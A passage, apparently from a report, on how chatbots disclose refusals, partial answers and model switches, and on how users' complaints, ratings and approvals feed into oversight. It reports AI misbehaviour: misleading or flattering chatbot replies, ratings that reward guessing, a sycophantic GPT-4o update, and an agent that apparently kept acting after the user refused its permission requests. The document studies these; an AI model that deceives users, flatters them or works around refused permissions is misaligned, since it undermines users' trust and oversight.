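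The Digital Services Act comes closer to what a refused user might want. A statement of reasons under Article 17 must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the company relied on, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. Article 20 also requires most online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and platforms cannot leave those complaints entirely to automated systems.

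Whether Article 17 applies to a chatbot depends on what the company restricted. The article covers restrictions on information that users provide and a hosting service stores. A refusal withholds text that the model would have written, so on the most natural reading Article 17 does not cover it. The argument for applying Article 17 is stronger if the provider takes down a conversation that a user has shared through a public link, or suspends an account because of files the user uploaded. Because Article 17 applies to hosting services, treating a chatbot's web search as a search engine under the Act would not by itself bring refusals under it.

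The Digital Content Directive may matter more for model changes. If a change makes a service noticeably worse for a consumer, the trader must generally give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can usually cancel free of charge within 30 days. Retiring a model that a subscriber relied on could count as such a change, depending on the contract and how much worse off the subscriber is.

The American laws apply to chatbots that act as companions, which each state defines differently. New York requires a reminder at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California requires similar reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are children. It also requires operators to publish their suicide and self-harm protocol, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring an explanation of a guardrail.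 A user who read the protocol could learn why the chatbot had offered a crisis line, although the law does not require the chatbot to explain this in the conversation.

### Drafting a notice for a switched model

Suppose a woman editing a eulogy for her father asks Model A to make a paragraph about his last weeks less bleak. A router classifies the message as a sign of distress and sends it to Model B, which replies more formally and suggests that she talk to someone she trusts. If she isn't told about the switch, she might think that Model A had turned cold, or that she had written something wrong.

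A notice could read:

> **Model B wrote this reply instead of Model A, which you selected.** We automatically send some messages about sensitive personal subjects to Model B, and we sometimes do this by mistake. Your next message will go to Model A unless we switch that one too.
>
> *Report a mistaken switch* | *See how switching works*

The first sentence tells her what changed, so she won't judge Model A by a reply it didn't write. The second gives the reason without claiming she is distressed. It also says the router makes mistakes, which makes it easier for her to report one. The third tells her what will happen next, so she doesn't need to start a new conversation or remove every mention of death from her request.

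The software that made the switch should produce the notice from its own records, because Model B may not have a record of why it received the message. The wording should also match how the router works. If Model B will keep answering for the rest of the conversation, as happens by default when Anthropic's filters switch models, the third sentence should include this and explain how to switch back. A switch caused by a usage limit needs a different notice, such as "You've reached your limit for Model A, so Model B will answer until 3 p.m."

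The notice leaves out the phrase that triggered the switch, because the same system might also handle questions about weapons. The wording "sensitive personal subjects" is vague for the same reason, and because someone in a crisis might feel watched if told that the system had detected distress. The linked page can list the main subjects that cause a switch.

Before using the notice, the provider should test how people understand it. It could show one group the full notice and another only the name of the model, then ask both, "Why do you think a different model answered?" With about 100 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 40% to 60%. It should also read the wrong answers. If many people think the switch was a punishment, the notice's second sentence needs rewriting, even if they rate the notice as clear.

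## Telling honest explanation from manipulation

A provider can gain from a user's false belief about a refusal. If a chatbot says a limit is for safety when it exists to save money, the user has less reason to complain or look for a better service. This would be a dark pattern, a design or conversational habit that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. The term comes from websites and apps, where a hidden opt-out is a typical example.

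The invented messages below show four ways this could happen when a chatbot withholds something.

| Message | What the user may wrongly believe | What the provider could gain |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't feel comfortable talking about that." | I upset the chatbot | The user doesn't think about the company that set the rule |
| "To keep you safe, I can't read this document", when the free plan has a page limit | The limit protects me | Nobody complains about the free plan |
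| A vague answer with no sign that anything is missing | That's all there is to know | Fewer refusals to explain |
| "We've adjusted this response to give you the best experience." | I've been told the reason | The user stops asking |

Messages like these don't prove bad intent. A model could pick up the first from human writing, and safety training that rewards general answers could produce the third. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines dark patterns in chatbots by their effect on users, whether or not anybody planned them. This definition is practical because outsiders can rarely see a company's intentions, but it means that finding a dark pattern doesn't prove anyone meant to deceive. The case for deliberate manipulation is much stronger if the provider knows that a message misleads people and keeps it because the misunderstanding is useful.

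### Which manipulative responses people notice

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, all regular chatbot users. The researchers had identified 11 dark patterns from earlier research and 482 reported incidents, and wrote a scenario for each pattern. Participants read two responses to the same request, one with the dark pattern and one without, and said whether either felt manipulative. None of the patterns was a refusal, so the study is only indirect evidence about how people would judge a misleading refusal.

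The results for six of the patterns show how much recognition varied.

| Pattern | Scenario | Noticed by (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | A chatbot playing a Disney princess makes sexual remarks to a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Brand favouritism | A question about bedroom lighting brings unrequested product recommendations | 31 |
| Simulated authority | The chatbot poses as a licensed counsellor | 29 |
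| Interaction padding | A simple coding question gets a needlessly long answer | 19 |
| Excessive flattery | The chatbot tells a user who asked for honesty that their IQ is in the top 1–2% | 17 |
| Hidden training sources | The chatbot gives details from an article behind a paywall | 15 |

Participants quickly spotted sales pitches and serious breaches of social rules, but more often missed behaviour that looked polite or thorough. People would probably also miss many limits that are set for commercial reasons but phrased as concern for the user, because they look polite, and many vague answers, because they may look simple.

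Users probably recognise manipulation less often in everyday use, where nobody asks them whether a response is manipulative or shows them a better one alongside it. The study's overall rate is also unclear. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). The lower figure fits the other results better, because the six patterns in the table account for 62 misses and the higher figure would leave only two misses for the other five patterns combined. The higher figure may include people who agreed that a response was manipulative only after the interviewer explained the pattern.

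Some participants mistook even dangerous responses for normal help. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. A participant called this "heart-warming", then felt deceived after reading the more responsible alternative. Others focused on whether the chatbot had completed the task, or trusted it more than their own judgement. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at noticing the patterns, although a sample of 34 could easily miss a modest advantage.

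Participants who noticed a dark pattern still preferred the manipulative response in 57 of the 310 cases (18%). Only one of 31 people preferred the product recommendations, but 10 of 19 preferred the response that drew on the paywalled article, which gave them something useful. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". A provider therefore can't show that a message is honest by showing that users prefer it.

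### Machine, mind and blame

Participants explained the chatbot's behaviour in three ways. Some thought it was trying to persuade them. Others said it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that it had no inner life but still described its responses in terms of care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues don't report how many people gave each explanation.

One study suggests that people who think a chatbot intends to persuade them may lower their defences, as they might with a person, while people who see it as only a machine may overlook subtle manipulation. The study didn't test either idea, and the first could easily be wrong, because most people become more guarded when they realise a salesperson is trying to persuade them.

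The mixed explanations help show why a refusal phrased as a feeling could mislead even someone who knows that a chatbot is software. The man who told Tang and colleagues that ChatGPT "didn't want to talk to me any longer" was angry with it as he might have been with a friend. A user who thinks this way may apologise or plead after reading "I don't feel comfortable", when checking the provider's rules would be more useful. Whether or not chatbots have anything like feelings, the user can't learn from the phrase which rule applied or who wrote it.

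Participants also disagreed about whom to blame, and their answers depended on the scenario. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people held the user responsible for being taken in by flattery. One participant thought that the company's disclaimer put it in a "grey area".

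A company may therefore escape blame when its chatbot's behaviour looks like a quirk of the technology. False references look like a malfunction, while a chatbot posing as a counsellor looks like something the company should have prevented. A misleading reason for a refusal could look like either.

### When people think an answer is too thin

People do notice some incomplete answers. Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom and the United States about deceptive responses in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025). The title refers to the media scholar Simone Natale's idea that technology can mislead people without any intention to deceive, through ordinary features that play on their habits of thought. A chatbot's fluent, confident answer can mislead people in this way.

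The most common complaint was over-simplification, which 118 people (54%) reported. Others reported outdated information (104 people), factual inaccuracies (87), misleading implications (59) and fabricated stories (36). The researchers included only people who said they had received deceptive responses, so these figures don't measure how common the problems are among all ChatGPT users. The researchers also supplied the categories, and some respondents might not have called a simplified answer deceptive without being offered that option.

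Some of the over-simplified answers may have been partial compliance, but the survey can't show how many, because ChatGPT might have withheld details under a safety rule, lacked the knowledge, or kept the answer short. The researchers also interviewed 12 of the respondents in early 2024. One, a university lecturer, complained that ChatGPT "wouldn't give me the actual content that would go into the lecture". Another said it came back with "yes or no or very little information". Neither comment explains why ChatGPT gave so little detail.

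Only half of the 12 people interviewed offered any explanation for deceptive responses. Three thought that ChatGPT tries to produce something that sounds right whatever the question. One suggested that it misreads certain words, and another that its training data might be wrong. None of these explanations involves ChatGPT having the information and holding it back. Nine people stressed that ChatGPT doesn't deceive people on purpose, including one who said, "I take it as incompetence".

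That view is reasonable for most errors, but it would also protect a provider whose chatbot was withholding information without saying so. Users who blame a thin answer on incompetence might try another tool or give up, but they would have no reason to ask which rule shaped the answer or whether it should apply to them.

Users in this study were more willing to blame ChatGPT's designers than to suspect deliberate deception. In the survey, about 50% held the designers responsible for misleading output, 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed users. Even so, 54% said they had kept using ChatGPT as before, while 39% had cut back and 7% had stopped.

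### Explanations that soothe without informing

An explanation can also mislead by making people feel they have learned something when they haven't. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. In a classic 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the reason was being in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

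In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got placebic ones, which said, for example, that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the mother's details to work out her calorie and nutrient needs.

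Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who got placebic explanations and all ten who got fuller ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the others did. The experiment was small, and chance could explain the difference between four people in ten and none (*p* of about 0.09). All the participants also had a background in IT, so other people might react differently. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the fuller explanations were untrue, and they gained people's trust by sounding specific.

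Eiband and colleagues quote Adrian Weller's warning that a company might use an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". But later experiments suggest that empty explanations don't always soothe people, and show more clearly what users miss.

In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 Americans learned to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the American state pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the correct age. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one (that this age would produce the most benefits), and a third got a useful one, such as that people who expect to live long should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

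| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

The group given useful explanations did significantly better than the group given empty ones, but their satisfaction with the AI assistant differed by at most half a point on a seven-point scale. People given empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people given none.

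The same researchers found a similar pattern with explanations in a chat box. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised chess puzzles with a computer assistant. An empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one named the tactic, such as attacking the king and a rook with the same pawn. People who read useful explanations scored higher in the later test than those who read empty ones, but the two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly.

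In both experiments the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Work with language models suggests that more elaborate explanations can mislead people. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to judge whether headlines or trivia statements were true, then let them revise their answers after seeing feedback from an AI system. False feedback changed beliefs more when it came with an explanation than when it only labelled the statement true or false. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, though less so when their logic was faulty.

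*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of a model's answers. Some participants saw the model's written reasoning, a summary of it, or a justification written afterwards, all of which could make wrong answers harder to detect. An explanation that presented the case both for and against the answer produced the least false trust. The same approach might work for refusals. A notice that gives the likely reason and says the system could be wrong may be less soothing than a confident one, but it gives users a better idea of whether to appeal.

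None of these experiments involved refusals, but they are strong grounds for doubting any provider that defends an explanation only by showing that users like or trust it.

### Is unannounced partial compliance honest?

People's liking for partial compliance raises the same problem. The case for not telling users that an answer is partial is that it avoids accusing them. Someone who asks how to recover deleted messages may want to read a dead relative's last texts. If the chatbot gives general advice and adds that it left out methods people use for spying, it casts suspicion on a user who did nothing to deserve it. Every answer also leaves something out, and a chatbot that listed all its omissions would be too tedious to use. A note about what is missing could also show someone with bad intentions what to look for.

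The argument against an undisclosed omission is that the user can't respond to it. The person with the deleted messages may conclude that the messages are gone for good and never visit a repair shop. They also can't report a mistake or explain that the phone is theirs. The provider records fewer refusals and perhaps higher satisfaction, even though the user has learned no more than they would have from an open refusal with the same general advice.

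A chatbot can disclose an omission without giving a reason that implies guilt, so the objection about accusing users is weaker than it looks. It could write, "I've kept this general and left out some recovery methods. A phone repair shop can tell you what's possible for your model." The user learns that there is more to know and where to find it, without any mention of spying.

A chatbot needs to mention an omission only if a guardrail caused it and the user would probably act differently if they knew, which answers the objection about endless lists of omissions. It doesn't need to tell someone who asks how bread rises that the answer skipped some chemistry, but it does need to tell someone deciding whether to give up on a relative's messages that other methods exist.

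The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss. If a person who may be suicidal asks about a medicine, even a tactful note that the answer leaves out certain doses could draw the person's attention to those doses. A provider could reasonably decide not to include a note in that case. It should still record the response internally as partial compliance, and the chatbot should not claim that the answer is complete if the user asks.

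For ordinary requests, then, the honest choice is usually to tell the user briefly that something was left out. None of the studies above compared partial answers with and without such a notice, so it is unclear how much the notice would lower user satisfaction. It might also prompt more users to press for the missing details, and a provider would want to measure that effect before using notices widely.

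### A proposed test: can users predict the chatbot?

The test proposed here is that an honest explanation of a refusal should improve users' predictions of what the chatbot will do, as well as their satisfaction. No provider or regulator is known to use this test for refusals, but the idea is well established in research on explaining AI, where it is called simulatability. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One tests whether a person can predict what a system will do, and the other tests whether they can predict how its behaviour would change if something about the case were different.

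People's satisfaction with an explanation is not a reliable measure of whether it improves their predictions. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes one study in which explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve predictions, and another in which they improved predictions without reliably making people more confident.

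Suppose a chatbot's free plan can't analyse documents longer than 20 pages, and a user uploads a 45-page hospital report. The provider is choosing between two notices:

- **Notice A:** "Your wellbeing matters to us, so we take extra care with documents like this one. We can't analyse it, but we're here if you'd like to talk."
- **Notice B:** "Free accounts can only analyse documents of up to 20 pages, and yours has 45. You can upload it in parts or use a paid plan."

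The provider shows each notice to 100 people and asks how satisfied they are. Each person then predicts whether the chatbot would analyse ten other documents on the free plan. It would analyse five of them, so guessing should produce a score of about 50%. One might be a three-page blood test, which the chatbot would analyse, and another a 60-page cookbook, which it wouldn't. Someone who believed notice A would probably get both wrong.

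These are the invented results:

| | Notice A | Notice B |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Correct predictions | 52% | 71% |

If the provider looked only at satisfaction, it would choose A, but people who read A did barely better than guessing. If people either know the answer or toss a coin, a score of 52% means they knew the answer for 4% of the documents (2 × 0.52 − 1), and a score of 71% means they knew it for 42%.

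People like A more but learn less from it, and chance is unlikely to explain either difference. If individual prediction scores have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, the true gap is probably between 14 and 24 points. If satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, A's true advantage is probably between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

The provider should choose B, then try to make it friendlier without losing the information. It could add "Sorry, we know this is frustrating" and run the test again. Satisfaction is a good way to choose between notices that inform people about equally well. But the provider shouldn't average the two scores, because high satisfaction could then make up for a notice that leaves people guessing. A provider that chose A after seeing these results would be knowingly letting users misunderstand.

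The provider should also test a bare refusal and an empty explanation, such as "We can't analyse this document because it isn't supported." Eiband and colleagues recommend the second comparison because people may react to the mere presence of a reason. If people who read the bare refusal also scored 52%, readers of notice A would have learned nothing from it.

A dishonest notice could still pass a simple version of the test. "To protect your wellbeing, we limit documents to 20 pages" would help people predict which documents the free plan accepts, even though the real motive is cost. The second kind of prediction can expose the false explanation. If the provider asks whether the same report would work on a paid plan, people who believe the limit protects them should say no, because paying wouldn't make a document safer. People who read notice B should say yes. The test should therefore include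 questions that people would answer incorrectly if they held the suspected false belief.

Someone also has to compare the notice with the provider's records, because people can make good predictions from a false explanation. The test should use documents or requests that the chatbot treats consistently. If it refuses a request 60% of the time at random, even a user who understands it perfectly can predict the result correctly only 60% of the time.

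On dangerous subjects, better predictions of what a chatbot will refuse could help people get round its filter. The provider could test only predictions about harmless requests near the boundary, such as whether a chatbot that won't explain how to make a poison will explain how to store bleach safely. A good notice should help people see that they can ask about storing bleach, without teaching them how to disguise a request for a poison.

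## Using users' complaints and ratings to oversee chatbots

A user who thinks a refusal was a mistake can click a thumbs-down button, send the provider a report, complain in public, gather evidence or write to a regulator. These routes reach different people and carry different information.

| Route | Who sees it | What it can tell them | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The provider, which may use it in training | Whether the user liked the response | Why, and whether the response was right |
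| Report or appeal | The provider's staff | Which response the user thinks was wrong | Problems that users didn't notice |
| Public complaint | Other users, journalists and the provider | What is bothering people | How many people it affects |
| Informal audit | Anyone who reads the results | A pattern that others can reproduce | The cause inside the system |
| Complaint to a regulator | A public authority | A possible breach of the law | Bad refusals that break no law |

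A detailed report can get quick results, as johnzfitch's did with the fault in Codex. A thumbs-down is much harder to act on, because the user may have disliked the refusal, the tone or a correct answer they didn't want to hear.

Regulators need details that point to a possible violation of the law. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account in its work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission collects complaints about deceptive business practices but doesn't resolve individual cases. The complaint "The chatbot is censoring me" gives either authority little to investigate, but a user who reports that a company replaced the model they paid for without telling them is at least describing something that might be unlawful.

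### When a report names the wrong cause

If ChatGPT refuses to summarize Joe Biden's family history, a user might report the refusal as political bias when the cause could be a description of violence. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged a biographical text about Biden's family that described the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of what the filter flagged in the paper's tests, including factual material on human rights violations in Turkmenistan.

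A reviewer who took the complaint at face value would probably check whether ChatGPT treats Democrats and Republicans differently. If it didn't, the reviewer might close the report, and the filter would keep blocking biographies that mention fatal accidents. If thousands of people sent similar reports, the provider might rewrite its rules on politics, which didn't cause the problem.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real political restrictions as faults. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead produced one describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China", which is hard to attribute to an oversensitive violence filter.

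A good report form therefore collects the facts separately from the user's theory. It could ask these questions:

| Question | What it helps the reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| Which response was the problem? You can remove private details. | The exact wording, which people may misremember |
| What did you want, and what did you get? | Whether this was a refusal, an evasion or partial compliance |
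| Did you see a notice or a different model name? | Whether a filter, router or usage limit was involved |
| Did you try again? What did you change, and what happened each time? | Whether chance could explain the result |
| What do you think caused it? (Optional) | The user's theory |
| What did this stop you from doing? | How urgent the problem is |

With the user's permission, the software should attach details the user can't see or may not think to mention, including the time, the subscription plan, the model version, any filter decision, and whether the chatbot was using files, search results or memory.

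A useful report about the Biden text might read, "I asked for a summary three times and got the same safety notice each time. It worked when I left out the paragraph about the crash. I think ChatGPT is hiding things about Biden." The theory is probably wrong, but the reviewer can use the second sentence to find the filter.

The provider should sort reports using its own records, but also count users' theories about why they were refused. If half the people blocked by a violence filter blame politics, the filter's notice needs rewriting. None of the studies here tested a form like this one. A provider could compare it with its existing form by counting how many reports from each give staff enough detail to reproduce the problem.

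### What people report about seven chatbots

Public complaints can show which problems people talk about most. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined discussions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen posted in 51 Reddit communities from November 2022 to June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. A language model picked out the risks people described and sorted them into seven categories from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its category matched the researchers' own label in 87% of a sample of 200.

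The paper's figures give these approximate shares for all seven chatbots together:

| Category | Share of reported risks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58% | False or inconsistent answers |
| Accountable and transparent | 16% | Too little information about the system |
| Secure and resilient | 9% | Disruptions and security weaknesses |
| Safe | 6% | Dangerous advice, emotional dependence and inappropriate content |
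| Fair | 5% | Stereotypes and unequal treatment |
| Privacy | 4% | Misuse or unwanted storage of personal data |
| Explainable | 1% | Reasoning that users can't follow |

The problems that made up a larger share of reports than expected differed by product: safety and fairness for ChatGPT, privacy for Gemini, and security and resilience, particularly unstable service, for Claude.

These differences don't show which chatbot is safest, because they are differences in shares of complaints rather than in complaints per user. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 complaints, of which 60 are about errors and four about privacy. If the provider fixes half of those errors, privacy complaints rise from 4% to nearly 6% of the total, although privacy is no worse. The researchers collected top-ranking posts, so complaints that other Reddit users found interesting are probably overrepresented.

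Complaints about refusals have no category of their own, so the user's theory of why the chatbot refused may determine how a complaint is classified. Someone who writes that the chatbot "stopped working" is describing an unreliable product. Another person might describe the same refusal as a secret rule, which sounds like a lack of transparency, or as political bias, which sounds like unfairness. The totals for each category therefore partly measure how people explain their problems.

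The researchers also did not check whether the complaints were true. One Gemini user wrote that opting out of training meant losing all chat history, which made the product "effectively unusable". The researchers call this a manipulative design, but a regulator would first have to check in Gemini's settings whether opting out has this effect. Posts like this are good leads for an investigation.

### Ordinary users as auditors

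A complaint is more convincing if other people can reproduce the problem. In autumn 2023, Penn State University held a three-week competition called the Bias-a-thon, in which students and staff looked for prompts that made AI systems produce biased output. The 52 participants submitted 75 valid prompts, mostly for ChatGPT, each with a screenshot and an explanation of the bias.

Many of the prompts were plain requests. One participant asked for pictures of academics winning awards at a computer science conference and got pictures of only men. Another guessed that the training data contained little about gay people, asked ChatGPT for ten love stories, and felt the guess was confirmed when none featured a gay couple.

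The second example shows how a folk theory can guide an audit that then seems to confirm it too easily. If a chatbot included a same-sex couple in one love story out of 20, ten stories would include none about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A hundred stories would be a much better test. Even if none of those included a same-sex couple, the audit wouldn't show whether the cause was the training data or something else.

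Guo, Venkit and colleagues, in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, ran 66 of the prompts 20 times on each of nine models. They counted 53 (80%) as reproducible, but their standard was generous. A prompt that asked for a choice counted if at least one model favoured the same option in more than 70% of its runs. A prompt that asked for a piece of writing counted if an AI judge found a single biased response from any model. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of responses, a harmless writing prompt would have an 84% chance of counting as reproducible after 180 runs (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰).

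Penn State's press release, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, claims more than the paper does. Guo and colleagues did not run experts' prompts alongside the participants', so they could not compare success rates. They interviewed nine participants and compared the participants' strategies with those that experts had published. Both groups used role play and invented scenarios, but only the participants drew on what they knew about religion, politics or under-represented groups. "Jailbreaking" is also an odd word for asking for a love story, which no chatbot is supposed to refuse.

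The competition is still good evidence that ordinary users can find problems where specialists may not look. Its entry format is also worth copying, because a prompt and a screenshot let others check the result even if they disagree with the explanation.

### Checking claims of censorship from outside

People who complain that a chatbot has started censoring a subject rarely have a record of how it behaved before. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system, AI Watchman, to keep such a record. They chose 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 that are heavily censored in China, then matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In summer 2025 the system began asking GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat every page, about once every two weeks. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter each week. The table shows how often each system refused or flagged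 a page.

| System | All pages | Topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

These results strongly support users' accusations that DeepSeek censors its answers. They may understate the censorship, because the system counts only open refusals and misses substituted text like the passage on Taiwan. DeepSeek was also very consistent, with only seven of the English pages getting a refusal in one round and an answer in another, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. Many of its refusals were the error message "Content Exists Risk". Both facts suggest a filter rather than a tendency learned in training.

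GPT-5 refused a smaller share of pages than GPT-4.1, which Dai and colleagues take as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But GPT-5 may have been more willing to copy out long articles without being any more open about controversial subjects. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models would have refused a little over 1% of pages.

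Length may not have been GPT-4.1's real reason for refusing to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs. It called the page "very long, detailed, and sensitive", yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

The system also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion jumped from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. These percentages came from only two and three pages, respectively.

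To see whether chance was responsible, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 four of the pages 100 times each. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular checks had recorded no refusals of that page. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, a single check has a one in four chance of recording no refusal.

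Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but they could not measure the increase precisely because they had no repeated tests from before September. They mention that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but describe any connection as speculation. A user who blamed the bill would have only the timing as evidence.

Monitoring like this is affordable but not cheap. The researchers estimate that weekly runs would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and that repeating requests to measure how much responses vary by chance could multiply the cost by 100. It would be cheaper to repeat only a few dozen borderline pages each round, and the rest when something seems to have changed. Someone investigating a complaint about ChatGPT should also test the app itself, because AI Watchman uses the API and asks for copies of encyclopedia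 articles, which few people request.

### Why ratings can reward guessing

Ratings are the easiest feedback to collect, but they can teach a chatbot the wrong lesson. Suppose users score responses out of 7, and on average give right answers 6, wrong answers 4.5 and refusals 3. These scores are illustrative, but their order matches the experiment in which people preferred false answers to refusals. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns an average of

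6*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*) = 4.5 + 1.5*p*

Even a chatbot that is always wrong (*p* = 0) scores 4.5, more than the 3 it would get for refusing. Training on these ratings alone would therefore reward guessing at any level of accuracy.

The same ratings can lead a provider to choose the worse of two chatbots. Suppose chatbot A answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and receives an average rating of 5.55. Chatbot B gives the same 700 right answers but refuses the other 300 questions, and its average is 5.10. A provider that relies on average ratings would choose A, even though A gave 300 wrong answers and B gave none.

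A chatbot can score higher by refusing only if a wrong answer scores less than a refusal. For example, a provider that wants the chatbot to answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right could check answers for accuracy and deduct 10.5 points from each wrong one, so that a wrong answer scores −6.

| Chance of being right | Guess, ratings alone | Guess, with the deduction | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
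| 0% | 4.50 | −6.0 | 3 |
| 50% | 5.25 | 0.0 | 3 |
| 75% | 5.63 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 5.85 | 4.8 | 3 |

If the checks caught only half of the wrong answers, the deduction for each one caught would have to double to 21 points. The right threshold also depends on the subject, since a 75% chance of being right is enough for a pub quiz but far too low for a dose of medicine.

Developers could check accuracy by using test questions with known answers, asking experts to review answers, or asking users for a second rating once they have had time to find out whether the answer was right. They could also use successful appeals to discourage mistaken refusals, so that the chatbot doesn't learn to refuse whenever it is unsure.

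Safety refusals need a separate score, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training, because users who want dangerous instructions will dislike being refused. Zheng and colleagues also found that reward models don't always match users' preferences.

Using ratings to train chatbots is risky even when they are only one signal among several. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

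### Supervising an agent

Users have a more direct role in oversight when they work with an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask the user for permission before acting, so the user's beliefs about the agent can affect what it is allowed to do.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73% thought they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 57% said they were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor. About a third said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a similar share said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

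These are people's own accounts of their habits. The researchers did not test whether those who felt they understood agents approved more requests, or whether their understanding was correct.

Such beliefs can be hard to check. After one participant had refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but kept working, and the participant concluded that it had "worked around" the refusals. The participant couldn't tell whether Codex had done so or had found a method that complied with them. A log of the commands Codex ran might have settled the question.

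Approvals, like ratings, can mislead a provider. One person said they worried about permissions at first, but after seeing so many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues warn that a system that learns from past approvals could mistake such fatigue for a preference.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrower belief, that a coding agent's finished work is correct. In the experiment, 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants missed the defect in 43 of the 71 usable attempts at these tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

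People were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they found and fixed it. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes where they hadn't. These results don't prove that confidence made people stop checking, because those who looked less closely also had less reason to doubt the code.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had included an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the obvious failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so the result needs replicating.

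Everyone's instructions included a warning that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, so a general warning like this is probably not enough. An agent could instead list the requirements that no check covered, which would give the user somewhere to start looking.
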